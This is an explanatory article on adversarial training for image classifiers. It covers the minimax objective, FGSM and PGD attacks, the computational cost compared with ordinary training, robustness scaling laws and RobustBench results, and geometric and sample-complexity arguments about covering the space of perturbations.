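# The computational cost of adversarial training and its assumption of a known perturbation family

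## What is adversarial training, and what must the defender fix in advance?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool with adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has deliberately changed so that a model gets them wrong, although the right answer has not changed. During training, an attack algorithm alters each input to increase the model's error on it, and the model then learns from the altered input paired with the original correct answer. The changes in an adversarial example can be tiny. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered photographs by an average of about 0.65% of the brightness range, which was enough to make an image classifier label all of them "ostrich".

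Critics raise two standing objections to adversarial training, both of which follow from how it works. It takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, and the defender has to decide beforehand what kinds of change an attacker may make.

Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples, which they found with a computationally intensive optimisation routine. They also tried mixing a constantly refreshed pool of these examples into the training data of a small handwritten-digit network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the optimisation with a one-step attack fast enough to run throughout training. Training on such attacks cut a digit classifier's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Multi-step attacks still fooled models trained this way, as Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021) recount in *Recent Advances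 in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained against a multi-step attack instead, and their version became standard.

### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total, called the score, is above zero. Suppose the input is a picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that a picture whose correct output is "yes" scores 0.9.

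An attacker may now move each number by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. That is 8 of the 255 steps on the brightness scale of an ordinary digital image. The attacker's best plan is to lower every number that has a positive weight and raise every number that has a negative one. A single move takes only about 0.0003 off the score, but there are 3,072 of them and they all pull the same way:

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

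The score drops from 0.9 to about −0.06, and the answer flips to "no".

In general, the attacker can shift a linear score by the size limit times the sum of the absolute weights, as Zhao (2026) derives in *From Approximation to Emergence*. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no single change gets larger. Doubling the picture's width and height, with weights of the same size, would raise the shift to 3.86.

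Random noise does far less damage. If each number moved by 8/255 in a random direction, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically shift by about 0.017, some 55 times less than under the attack. Training on noisy pictures is therefore a poor substitute for training on attacked ones. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained the digit classifier on pictures with the full permitted amount added or subtracted at random, it still misread 86.2% of attacked digits.

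Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same sum to make them fail. Szegedy and colleagues instead proposed that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets of the input space. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) summarises another account, in which adversarial examples arise from features of the data that predict the label well but become unreliable under small changes. The adversarial training procedure is the same whichever explanation is right.

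### The objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss, the loss being a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the average:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this formula, x is the input, y is its correct label, and δ (delta) is a change to the input. S is the perturbation set, meaning all the changes that the attacker may make to one input. L is the loss of a model with weights θ (theta) on the altered input x + δ, measured against the original label y. The inner "max" is the largest loss that any allowed change can cause, and the search for that change is called inner maximisation. E is the average over inputs and labels as they occur in the data. The outer "min" means choosing the weights that make this average of worst-case losses as small as possible.

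The online tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* stresses that the attacker moves second and knows the weights, because the "max" sits inside the "min". A model that brought the objective close to zero would withstand practically every change in S, however an attacker found it, but the objective contains no term for changes outside S.

For images, S is usually a norm ball, the set of all changes whose size, by some fixed measure, is within a radius ε (epsilon). The ℓ∞ measure takes the largest single change, so an ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel, but each one only slightly, as in the linear example. The ℓ2 measure is straight-line distance. The ℓ1 measure adds up the absolute changes, so an attacker can concentrate the whole allowed change on a handful of pixels.

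### Two ways to search for the worst change

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that finding the exact worst change is infeasible for any sizeable network. Adversarial training therefore relies on an approximate search. The two usual searches follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each input number, the gradient gives the direction of change that raises the loss and how steeply the loss rises.

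The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, runs as follows in its ℓ∞ form:

1. Compute the gradient at the original input.
2. Keep only its sign, plus or minus, for each input number.
3. Move every number by the full radius in that direction.

The formula is x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L), where ∇L is the gradient. On a linear classifier, this is the attack worked out above, and no ℓ∞ attack of the same radius is stronger. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so a single large step may not increase the loss much.

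Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps and checks the direction again before each one:

1. Start from a random point inside the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point.
3. Move every number by a small step α (alpha) in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project: wherever a number now lies more than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit.
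5. Repeat from 2 for a set number of steps.

Each step computes x_next = Π(x_now + α · sign(∇L)), where α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and Π projects the result back into the allowed region. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. Without the projection, seven steps could move a pixel value by up to 14/255, which is outside that radius.

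### One training step from start to finish

The linear classifier is small enough that we can work through a whole step. Let its loss on a "yes" picture be ln(1 + e^(−score)), the usual loss for a yes-or-no question. At the clean score of 0.9, the loss is 0.34.

1. Attack the picture. FGSM moves all 3,072 numbers by 8/255, the score falls to −0.06, and the loss rises to 0.73.
2. Keep the label. The altered picture still counts as a "yes".
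3. Compute the gradient again, this time with respect to the weights and at the altered picture. Raising a weight slightly lowers the loss by 0.516 times the matching pixel value, per unit of weight.
4. Update the weights. With a learning rate of 0.001, each weight rises by 0.000516 times its pixel value. If the squares of the pixel values average 0.25, the score of the altered picture climbs by 0.40, from −0.06 to 0.33.

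No weight has changed by more than about 0.0005, which is too little to change any weight's sign. The same altered picture is therefore still the strongest attack, and the classifier now labels it correctly.

A real run repeats this many thousands of times on batches of pictures whose updates conflict with one another, and it attacks every batch afresh because the weights have changed. It also relies on a shortcut, because step 3 treats the attacker's change as fixed even though the best change depends on the weights being adjusted. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum, but neither condition holds exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues nonetheless saw the loss on attacked inputs fall steadily during training, and according to the tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, the shortcut works better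 when the attack is stronger.

### How researchers measure the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and radius. Ideally, robust accuracy would count only inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change, but nobody can check every change. Published figures are upper bounds because an input counts as correct if the attack fails to find a change that causes an error.

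Plain PGD can greatly overstate a model's robustness, as Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, so PGD has no direction to follow and the model looks robust when it isn't. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are self-adjusting versions of PGD with different losses, one searches for the smallest change that flips the answer, and one uses only the model's outputs and no gradients. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and the gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models.

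AutoAttack is now the standard test, though Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test. One model on the RobustBench leaderboard has 71.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but this falls to 64.20% when testers add adversarial examples generated against the model it was derived from.

Most of the numbers come from two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual ℓ∞ radius is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, an ordinarily trained network reaches 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while the method of Mądry and colleagues reaches 87.14% and 44.04%. The top entry, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks first, reaches 93.68% and 73.71% using 300 million synthetic training images.

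Robust models are usually somewhat less accurate on clean images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design and found the robust models 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average. The gap was 7.9 points for the models with an exact counterpart, so loose matching does not explain it. One reason for the gap, according to Zhao, is that a classifier can do very well on clean images by adding up many faint cues, but an attacker can push all of them the wrong way at once, so a robust classifier has to do without them.

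### The four choices

Before training begins, the defender must choose a perturbation family, a radius, a rule for labels and an attack procedure. The following sections examine the drawbacks of these choices.

The perturbation family is the kind of change that the attacker may make, such as ℓ∞ noise, rotation or simulated fog. Mądry and colleagues treat it as the starting point, because without a set S there is no objective to minimise. They chose ℓ∞ noise as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person" and said that fuller notions of similarity were still needed. An attacker can use a different family, and an attack from a family not included in training is called an unforeseen attack.

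The radius limits the size of the change. If it is too small, the training covers only weak attacks, and if it is too large, the task becomes impossible. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture a uniform grey, and no classifier could then tell the pictures apart. Bai and colleagues note that the standard method also applies the same radius to every input, however close that input is to another class.

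Every altered input keeps the original's label, and nobody checks the altered images to confirm that it still applies. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to a labeller who copies the answer from a nearby point. Croce and colleagues rely on perturbation radii small enough that the copied label should still be correct; if it is not, the model trains on a wrong label.

The attack procedure is the search itself, including its number of steps, step size and starting point. Training against a weak search can leave a network vulnerable to stronger ones. When Mądry and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM attacks at a radius of 8/255, the networks learned to resist FGSM but had no robustness against PGD. PGD is a stronger search but takes more computation, because each of its steps needs a forward and backward pass through the network before the weights can be updated once.

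## How much more does adversarial training cost than ordinary training?

With the usual ten-step attack, each model update takes roughly nine times as much computation as in ordinary training. The ratio for a complete run is often far higher, because larger networks and more training images keep improving robust accuracy at sizes where they barely improve clean accuracy.

### Counting the passes

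A forward pass computes a network's output from an input, and a backward pass computes gradients from the error in that output. Ordinary training uses one pass of each kind per update, and a K-step attack adds K more of each. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack therefore uses eleven pairs of passes per update, which suggests that it should take eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

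An attack step takes less computation than an ordinary training update because its backward pass can skip the weight gradients. In an ordinary update, the backward pass calculates the gradient with respect to each layer's input and the gradient with respect to its weights. The previous layer's gradients depend on the first, and the weight update uses the second. Calculating each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so an ordinary update takes about as much as three forward passes. The attack changes only the image, so it doesn't use the weight gradients, and each attack step takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes.

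By this count, the method of Mądry and colleagues needs the equivalent of 2K forward passes for a K-step attack and three for the update, or (2K + 3)/3 times the compute of ordinary training. That is 5.7 times for their seven-step attack and 7.7 times for a ten-step attack.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the figure for ten steps at nine. They train with TRADES, a loss function that penalises wrong answers on clean images and also any difference between the answers on the clean and altered versions. TRADES needs extra passes on the clean image:

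| Part of one update | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ten attack steps, at two each | 20 |
| Answer on the clean image, for the attack to work against | 1 |
| Forward passes on the clean and altered images, for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both images, with weight gradients | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

Adversarial training takes 27 passes, nine times the three that ordinary training takes. Bartoldson and colleagues got the same total using a software tool that counts operations. Reusing the model's output on the clean input would save one pass.

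Other papers give different multiples for the same ten steps. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) says training takes ten times as much computation. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, count a full backward pass for every attack step, which works out to eleven for plain PGD training. Two papers that report multiples of eight and eleven may therefore differ only in how they count computation.

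Measured times roughly agree with the count above. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training set. PGD training took 6,954 seconds and one-step FGSM training took 1,996. An FGSM update takes 1.7 times the computation of an ordinary one by that count, so these times put PGD training at nearly six times the computation of ordinary training. Peak memory was about the same, at 1.30 and 1.39 gigabytes, because the attack steps run one after another. Methods with fewer attack steps take less time, though some of them fail in ways a later section describes.

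### Larger networks, more images and longer runs

The ninefold figure compares two updates of the same network. In practice, the most robust models are also much larger than clean accuracy alone would require. Gowal and colleagues entered three networks on the RobustBench leaderboard in 2021, all trained with 100 million synthetic images. From the smallest to the largest, clean accuracy rose only from 87.35% to 88.74%, but robust accuracy rose from 58.50% to 66.10%, according to the model list kept by Croce and colleagues. Extra images matter as much, since an earlier entry from Gowal and colleagues used the same large design without added data and reached 57.14% robust accuracy.

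The smallest network that Debenedetti and colleagues list has 36 million weights and needs 10.5 billion operations (single additions or multiplications) for one forward pass. The largest has 266 million weights and needs 77.6 billion operations, or 7.4 times as many. Lengthening training from 100 to 400 epochs multiplies the computation by four. With the factor of nine for the attack, the largest recipe needs about 270 times as much computation as a short, ordinary run of the smallest network. One run of the largest recipe took more than 16 days on a machine with four Nvidia V100 graphics processors (GPUs), or over 1,500 GPU-hours, on images only 32 pixels wide.

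Testing adds to the compute required, so researchers often use less thorough tests. Debenedetti and colleagues and Bartoldson and colleagues used a 40-step PGD attack for routine checks because AutoAttack took too much compute to run each time. The PGD attack overestimates accuracy by about one percentage point. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tests on a quarter of the CIFAR images and leaves out one of AutoAttack's four attacks, which raises its scores about half a point above the leaderboard's. These differences are small, but as large as many of the improvements that papers report.

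### ImageNet

At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture, and its training set has 26 times as many pictures. One pass through ImageNet therefore processes almost 1,300 times as many pixels, even without adversarial attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues judged it impractical to repeat their study on ImageNet.

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) reported an early success at this scale in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, which added layers that filter noise out of a network's internal features. With adversarial training, their network kept 55.7% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, compared with 27.9% for the best earlier result. Under a 2,000-step attack, its accuracy fell to 42.6%. Counting each step as two forward passes, running the longer attack on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures would take 200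 million forward passes, as much work as about 50 epochs of ordinary training.

By March 2025, the best ImageNet entry on the leaderboard had reached 59.68% accuracy under AutoAttack, up from 29.22% for a 2019 entry. Xie and colleagues used a different attack, so the gain since their work is hard to state exactly.

Adversarial training takes less compute when it is used only to adapt a network that someone else has already trained. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares 1,440 such set-ups, built from 40 existing networks and six datasets, with adaptation lasting either 5 or 50 epochs. The attack still multiplies the compute for each epoch by ten, but there are far fewer epochs. When the compute budget for adaptation was small, the best starting points were networks that had already gone through adversarial training on ImageNet. Much of the computation is then done by whoever trained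 the starting network, and this saves compute overall only if many people reuse that network.

### What more computation buys

Ordinary classifiers get close to 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether robust classifiers could match that through scale alone. They trained WideResNets, a standard design, in eight sizes from 6 million to 316 million weights. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so they made more with image generators and trained on sets of 5 million to 100 million. With few exceptions, they trained each network on each picture only once, altered by a ten-step attack within 8/255.

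They also varied the quality of the synthetic images, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. The seven sets of images had FIDs ranging from 35.54 (poor) to 1.65 (very good). The whole project took 238 training runs and more than 10²² operations.

The main formula they fitted to the results has three terms:

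L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here L is the test loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked pictures. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the training set grows, and E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. For perfect synthetic pictures, the fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. Poorer pictures raise E, so the loss levels off at a higher value.

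Progress is slow because the exponents are small. Halving the first term requires a network 18 times as large, and halving the second requires a training set 20 times as large. Since computation is proportional to N times D, halving both terms takes about 370 times as much computation.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that an adversarial training run takes about 7,822 × N × D operations. The equivalent for language models is 6 × N × D, where D counts tokens (word fragments). The multiplier is much larger for adversarial training because the attack multiplies the work and because an image network applies each weight at many places in the picture.

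Their largest model only sorts thumbnails into ten classes, but it has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, including 300 million distinct synthetic ones. The formula puts its training at 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. That is about one twenty-eighth of the language-model rule's figure for Llama-7B, a 2023 language model with 6.7 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens.

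For images with an FID of 1.65, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which add up to a loss of 0.695. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to accuracy with the linear formula accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, which gives a predicted accuracy of 73.6% for this loss. The model scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous record from Wang and colleagues (2023).

Part of that gain came from using computation more efficiently. According to the fits, earlier teams had trained networks that were too large on too few pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network of 79 million weights with the same amount of computation as the old record holder, which had 267 million. The smaller network was trained on more pictures and scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. It also takes less than a third of the computation to run after training.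 With good synthetic pictures, the network and the training set should grow at about the same rate.

Further growth would probably bring much smaller gains. At the same picture quality, the formula predicts about 76% accuracy with ten times the computation of the record run, about 78% with a hundred times, and about 84% with unlimited computation. With perfect pictures as well, the limit is 90%, close to the accuracy that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for people looking at attacked pictures. They calculate that reaching human level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times the record run. 25,000 of the leading GPUs of 2024 would need some 3,000 years to do this. The best use of that computation, according to the formula, would be to train a network of about 3 trillion weights on 45 trillion perfect pictures.

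The slow climb is better supported than the ceiling. The largest runs behind the fit used about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so the forecast extends nearly ten orders of magnitude beyond the data. The ceiling also depends on the choice of curve. A second formula from the same paper puts E at 0.52, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%. A third method fits a plain power law, which has no ceiling. For one of the synthetic datasets, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below the main formula's minimum of 0.56 for that dataset. All of these fits assume WideResNets and ten-step training, and Bartoldson and colleagues expect better algorithms and network designs to change the numbers.

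Debenedetti and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 models, varying the network size, the loss function, the number of attack steps (from 1 to 10), the length of training and whether the training set included a million synthetic images. They sorted the runs into 19 bands by computation, took the best AutoAttack score in each, and fitted a power law. Accuracy grew in proportion to the number of operations raised to the power 0.01. Ten times the computation would therefore raise their best model's accuracy from 60.14% by about 1.4 points. The formula of Bartoldson and colleagues gives a gain of 2.4 points for the 2024 record holder. Electricity use rose almost in proportion to computation.

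The lower figure is probably due in part to the data. A million synthetic pictures is far fewer than 300 million, and Debenedetti and colleagues found that accuracy grew faster with computation when they used the extra pictures. They also got only 59.92% when they followed the recipe behind a reported 63.58%, and carefully checking the code and settings did not close the gap. By their fit, gaining those 3.7 points through computation alone would take several hundred times as much, so details of the training set-up can matter more than a very large increase in computation.

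### Has the forecast held?

The main RobustBench records in Croce and colleagues' March 2025 list are below. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Test | Radius | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

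The 2024 model of Bartoldson and colleagues leads the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list of Croce and colleagues. Just below it, at 73.10%, is a model made with MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after training. In July 2026 Bunzel ranked the same MeanSparse model first, at 75.28%. The figure on the list is probably lower because Croce and colleagues accept results from stronger, purpose-built attacks as well as from AutoAttack.

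The record has therefore risen by at most 1.6 points since 2024, whichever number one accepts. This fits the forecast of slow growth but is a weak test of it. All 98 of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models that Bunzel took from the leaderboard date from 2024 or earlier, so the rise may be small partly because fewer teams are submitting models. No entry is close enough to 84% or 90% to show whether a ceiling exists.

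*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations of images as a training signal, in addition to the images it generates. Combining the two improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The method still relies on adversarial training, as do the other competitive models on RobustBench.

### Do synthetic pictures inflate the scores?

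If a training set contains pictures that closely resemble the test pictures, a high score may be a poor measure of how the model will handle new ones. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that this has happened on the leaderboard. The record model was trained on 30,000 different synthetic pictures for each of the 10,000 test pictures. A generator that produces so many pictures will make some near-duplicates of test pictures by chance.

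Pan and colleagues report that the synthetic sets are much more similar to the test set than CIFAR-10's training pictures are. The test pictures that gained the most robustness also had the closest synthetic lookalikes. When they kept only the synthetic pictures most similar to the test set, in some cases just 1% of the total, they got robustness comparable to that from the full set.

The 1% result can't be used to reduce the computation needed for training, because choosing those pictures requires access to the test set. But it suggests that much of the benefit comes from a small number of lookalikes. One could argue that a generator good enough to produce lookalikes of the test pictures by chance would do the same for any new pictures of the same kind. If so, the scores are a fair guide to performance on new CIFAR-style photographs and misleading only for photographs from other sources.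 A newly collected test set could help settle this.

The dispute also affects the scaling formula, since Bartoldson and colleagues fitted it to results on the same 10,000 test pictures. The term that shrinks with more training pictures may partly measure how many of those pictures closely resemble the test pictures. If so, the formula overestimates how much extra data would help in a less familiar setting.

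Pan and Yao, who both worked on the 2025 criticism, exclude synthetic and other outside data from their own benchmark. Their 18-layer network, trained with PGD and averaged weights on only the original CIFAR-10 pictures, reaches 50.49% under AutoAttack. The 18-layer network that Gowal and colleagues trained with 100 million synthetic pictures reaches 58.50%. The two recipes differ in other ways too, but the eight-point gap gives a rough idea of how much outside data can add to a leaderboard score.

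## Must training cover the whole space of perturbations?

Training does not have to try every change an attacker could make to a picture, because a gradient search usually finds a damaging change within a few steps. Making the model withstand attacks on new pictures is harder, because adversarial training attacks only the pictures in the training set.

### The number of allowed changes

Under the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, an attacker may leave a colour value alone or move it by up to 8 whole steps either way, which makes 17 options. If we ignore the values that would run past black or white, the 3,072 values of one picture allow

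17^3072 ≈ 10^3780

different versions. A ten-step attack looks at about ten of them.

The training objective contains only the largest loss in the perturbation set. If that loss is low, the loss on every other perturbed version of the input is at least as low, so the model doesn't have to learn the answer to each version separately, which would be hopeless. On a linear classifier, a single FGSM step reaches the worst version, so the attacker doesn't have to find it by trial and error.

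Deep networks don't have that guarantee, so Mądry and colleagues tested how much the result of the search depends on where it starts. For each of several pictures, they started PGD from 100,000 random points around the picture and let each run continue until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended about as far apart as randomly chosen points, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. So it seems to matter little which of these points PGD finds. PGD does miss some worse points, since measured accuracy is about one percentage point lower under AutoAttack, but the number of possible versions of a picture is not the main obstacle.

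### Gaps between the training pictures

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) makes a stronger argument. It concerns the space between training pictures, so it would hold even if the search around every picture were perfect. The argument uses four geometric terms.

The data manifold is the set of all natural inputs, treated as a smooth surface inside the much larger space of possible inputs. Most combinations of 3,072 colour values look like static, and very few look like photographs. The surface has k dimensions, one for each independent way a natural input can vary, while the whole space has d dimensions.

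The codimension is d − k, the number of independent directions that lead off the surface. A sheet of paper in a room has codimension 1. The number is far larger for photographs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli estimate that the pictures in one CIFAR-10 class vary along only 10 to 20 dimensions, which leaves more than 3,050 directions off the surface (*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, 2026).

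The tube of radius ε contains every point within ε of the manifold. A robust classifier must classify every point in the tube correctly, and the tube has all d dimensions even when the manifold has only two. A δ-cover is a set of samples such that every point on the manifold lies within δ of at least one sample.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model adversarial training as a learner that is correct inside a ball around each training example and may do anything elsewhere. They compare it with the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Their main result, Theorem 2, is that in some settings nearest neighbour needs exponentially fewer samples than the ball-based learner to classify the whole tube correctly.

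Theorem 3 gives the reason. Let r be the shortest distance from the manifold to the ideal boundary, which lies midway between two classes. The classes are then at least 2r apart. Let the training balls also have radius r. A point in the tube is at most ε from the manifold and at most ε + δ from the closest sample.

- The ball-based learner needs the point to be inside a ball, so ε + δ must be at most r. Samples may leave gaps of δ = r − ε.
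- Nearest neighbour only needs the closest sample to be from the right class. Samples from the wrong class are at least 2r − ε away, so ε + δ may be as large as that, and the gaps may be δ = 2(r − ε).

Nearest neighbour therefore manages with samples twice as far apart. On a line this halves the number of samples, but in k dimensions it can divide the number by 2^k. Theorem 4 works this out for two flat, parallel surfaces with r = 1. The ball-based learner then needs at least

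(2 / √(1 + ε))^k ≥ 2^(k/2)

times as many samples as nearest neighbour. For k = 20, close to the estimate for a CIFAR-10 class, the factor is at least 1,024. At ε = 0.5 it is about 18,000.

### A square in 3,072 dimensions

Theorem 4 depends on the dimension of the data. Theorems 5 and 6 bring in the codimension by comparing volumes. The balls together fill at most the number of balls times the volume of one ball, and Theorem 5 divides this by the volume of the tube to bound the share of the tube they cover. If the number of samples stays fixed while the codimension grows, that share shrinks towards zero.

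Theorem 6 turns the comparison into a count. To cover the tube of radius 1 around a flat surface with sides of length s, using balls of radius 1, the learner needs at least

n ≥ s^k × Γ(d/2 + 1) / (π^(k/2) × Γ((d − k)/2 + 1))

of them, where Γ is the function that extends the factorial to fractions. For a two-dimensional square this simplifies to s² × d / (2π).

A square of side 10 in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images can be covered by balls of radius 1 centered on a grid of samples spaced √2 apart. Dividing the square's area by the area of a grid cell gives 50 samples, or 64 if the grid must have whole rows. Covering the tube, which contains every point within distance 1 of the square, takes at least 100 × 3,072 / (2π), or 48,892 samples. The 50 balls that cover the square fill at most 0.1% of the tube's volume.

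This is because, in so many dimensions, nearly all of the tube's volume lies close to its outer wall, almost a full unit from the square. A ball of radius 1 reaches that far only directly above its centre. Each ball has only as much volume as the part of the tube over a disc of radius 0.026.

The count is so high partly because the balls and the tube have the same radius. Suppose the defender trains with radius 1 but the attacker is limited to 0.9. The condition behind Theorem 4 then allows gaps of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44, and about 263 grid points cover the tube, apart from a rim along the edges. This count does not depend on the number of surrounding dimensions. In this example, training at a slightly larger radius than the attacker's removes most of the problem, provided the larger balls do not reach another class.

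The result also depends on how one measures distance. The volume theorems use ℓ2 balls. An ℓ∞ ball is a cube, and 36 cubes would cover the entire ℓ∞ tube of this square because the square lines up with two of the axes. The set of natural photographs is neither flat nor lined up with the pixel axes, so neither 36 nor 48,892 applies to it.

More input dimensions seem to make attacks easier in practice. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) found this consistently across image datasets of many sizes and a range of network designs. It left open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

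### How much data robustness needs

The covering theorems describe a learner with no guarantees outside its balls, so a better learner might avoid their limits. For real images, a robust classifier does exist in principle. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that in four image datasets, images from different classes are much further apart than the usual attack radius. A boundary drawn through the gaps would be both accurate and robust, but its existence doesn't show that any method can find it from a limited number of examples.

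Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, answered this question for one of the simplest classification problems. The two classes are spherical Gaussians in d dimensions, centred on θ and −θ, where θ is a vector of length √d. Each coordinate has noise with standard deviation σ. They let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4), which is about the most noise that still allows 99% accuracy on new points after training on a single labelled example.

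Robust accuracy takes more. Against ℓ∞ attacks of radius ε, the number of examples n must satisfy

c / log d ≤ n / (ε²√d) ≤ c′

where c and c′ are constants that do not depend on d or ε. Above the upper limit, simply averaging the examples gives a classifier with at most 1% robust error. Below the lower limit, every learning algorithm has a robust error of almost one half on average, however much computation it uses. The upper limit applies to radii between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. For smaller radii, which at 3,072 dimensions means below about 0.034, one example is still enough.

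The √d comes from how small changes add up in a linear classifier. If the weights are the average of n examples, the score of a typical new point is about d. Each weight contains leftover noise of about σ/√n, which mostly cancels out on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make it add up. The absolute weights sum to roughly dσ/√n, and the attacker can shift the score by ε times that sum. To keep the shift below d, n has to exceed ε²σ², which is ε²√d up to a constant.

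The penalty is modest, since a problem with four times as many input values needs only about twice as many examples. It can also disappear when the data are distributed differently. In a second model from Schmidt and colleagues, every input value is exactly +1 or −1, and rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any attack with a radius below 1, so one example is enough for robust accuracy as well. In their experiments, a rounding layer greatly reduced the data needed on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

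In the worst case, the amount of data needed for robust classification grows exponentially with the number of input values. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, built a problem in which every input value is +1 or −1 except the last, which is tiny. The sign of the tiny value always gives the correct label, so an ordinary classifier needs only that value. An attacker can set it to zero, so a robust classifier must use the large values. These determine the label through a rule picked at random from all possible rules, which a learner can discover only by seeing every combination of the large values. With 50,000 training examples, 23 input values are enough to keep every learning algorithm's average robust accuracy below 51%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

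Prach and Lampert also proved a matching upper bound on the number of training examples needed. If some classifier is robust to ℓ∞ changes of size δ on inputs with values between 0 and 1, a nearest-neighbour classifier reaches 99% robust accuracy against changes half that size with 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d training examples, where d is the number of input values and ⌈1/δ⌉ is 1/δ rounded up. For δ = 0.1 and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, that is 37 × 10^3072 examples.

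A random rule gives a learner nothing to extrapolate from, but photographs are surely more regular than that. The exponential result therefore rules out a general guarantee that a robust classifier can be learned whenever one exists, but it is a poor estimate of how much data photographs require. Measurements on real images suggest instead that robust accuracy improves steadily with more data. Schmidt and colleagues trained on subsets of various sizes and needed many more examples to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. Bartoldson and colleagues found the same pattern in their scaling laws, where synthetic images improved robustness, and some of the extra data doesn't need human labels.

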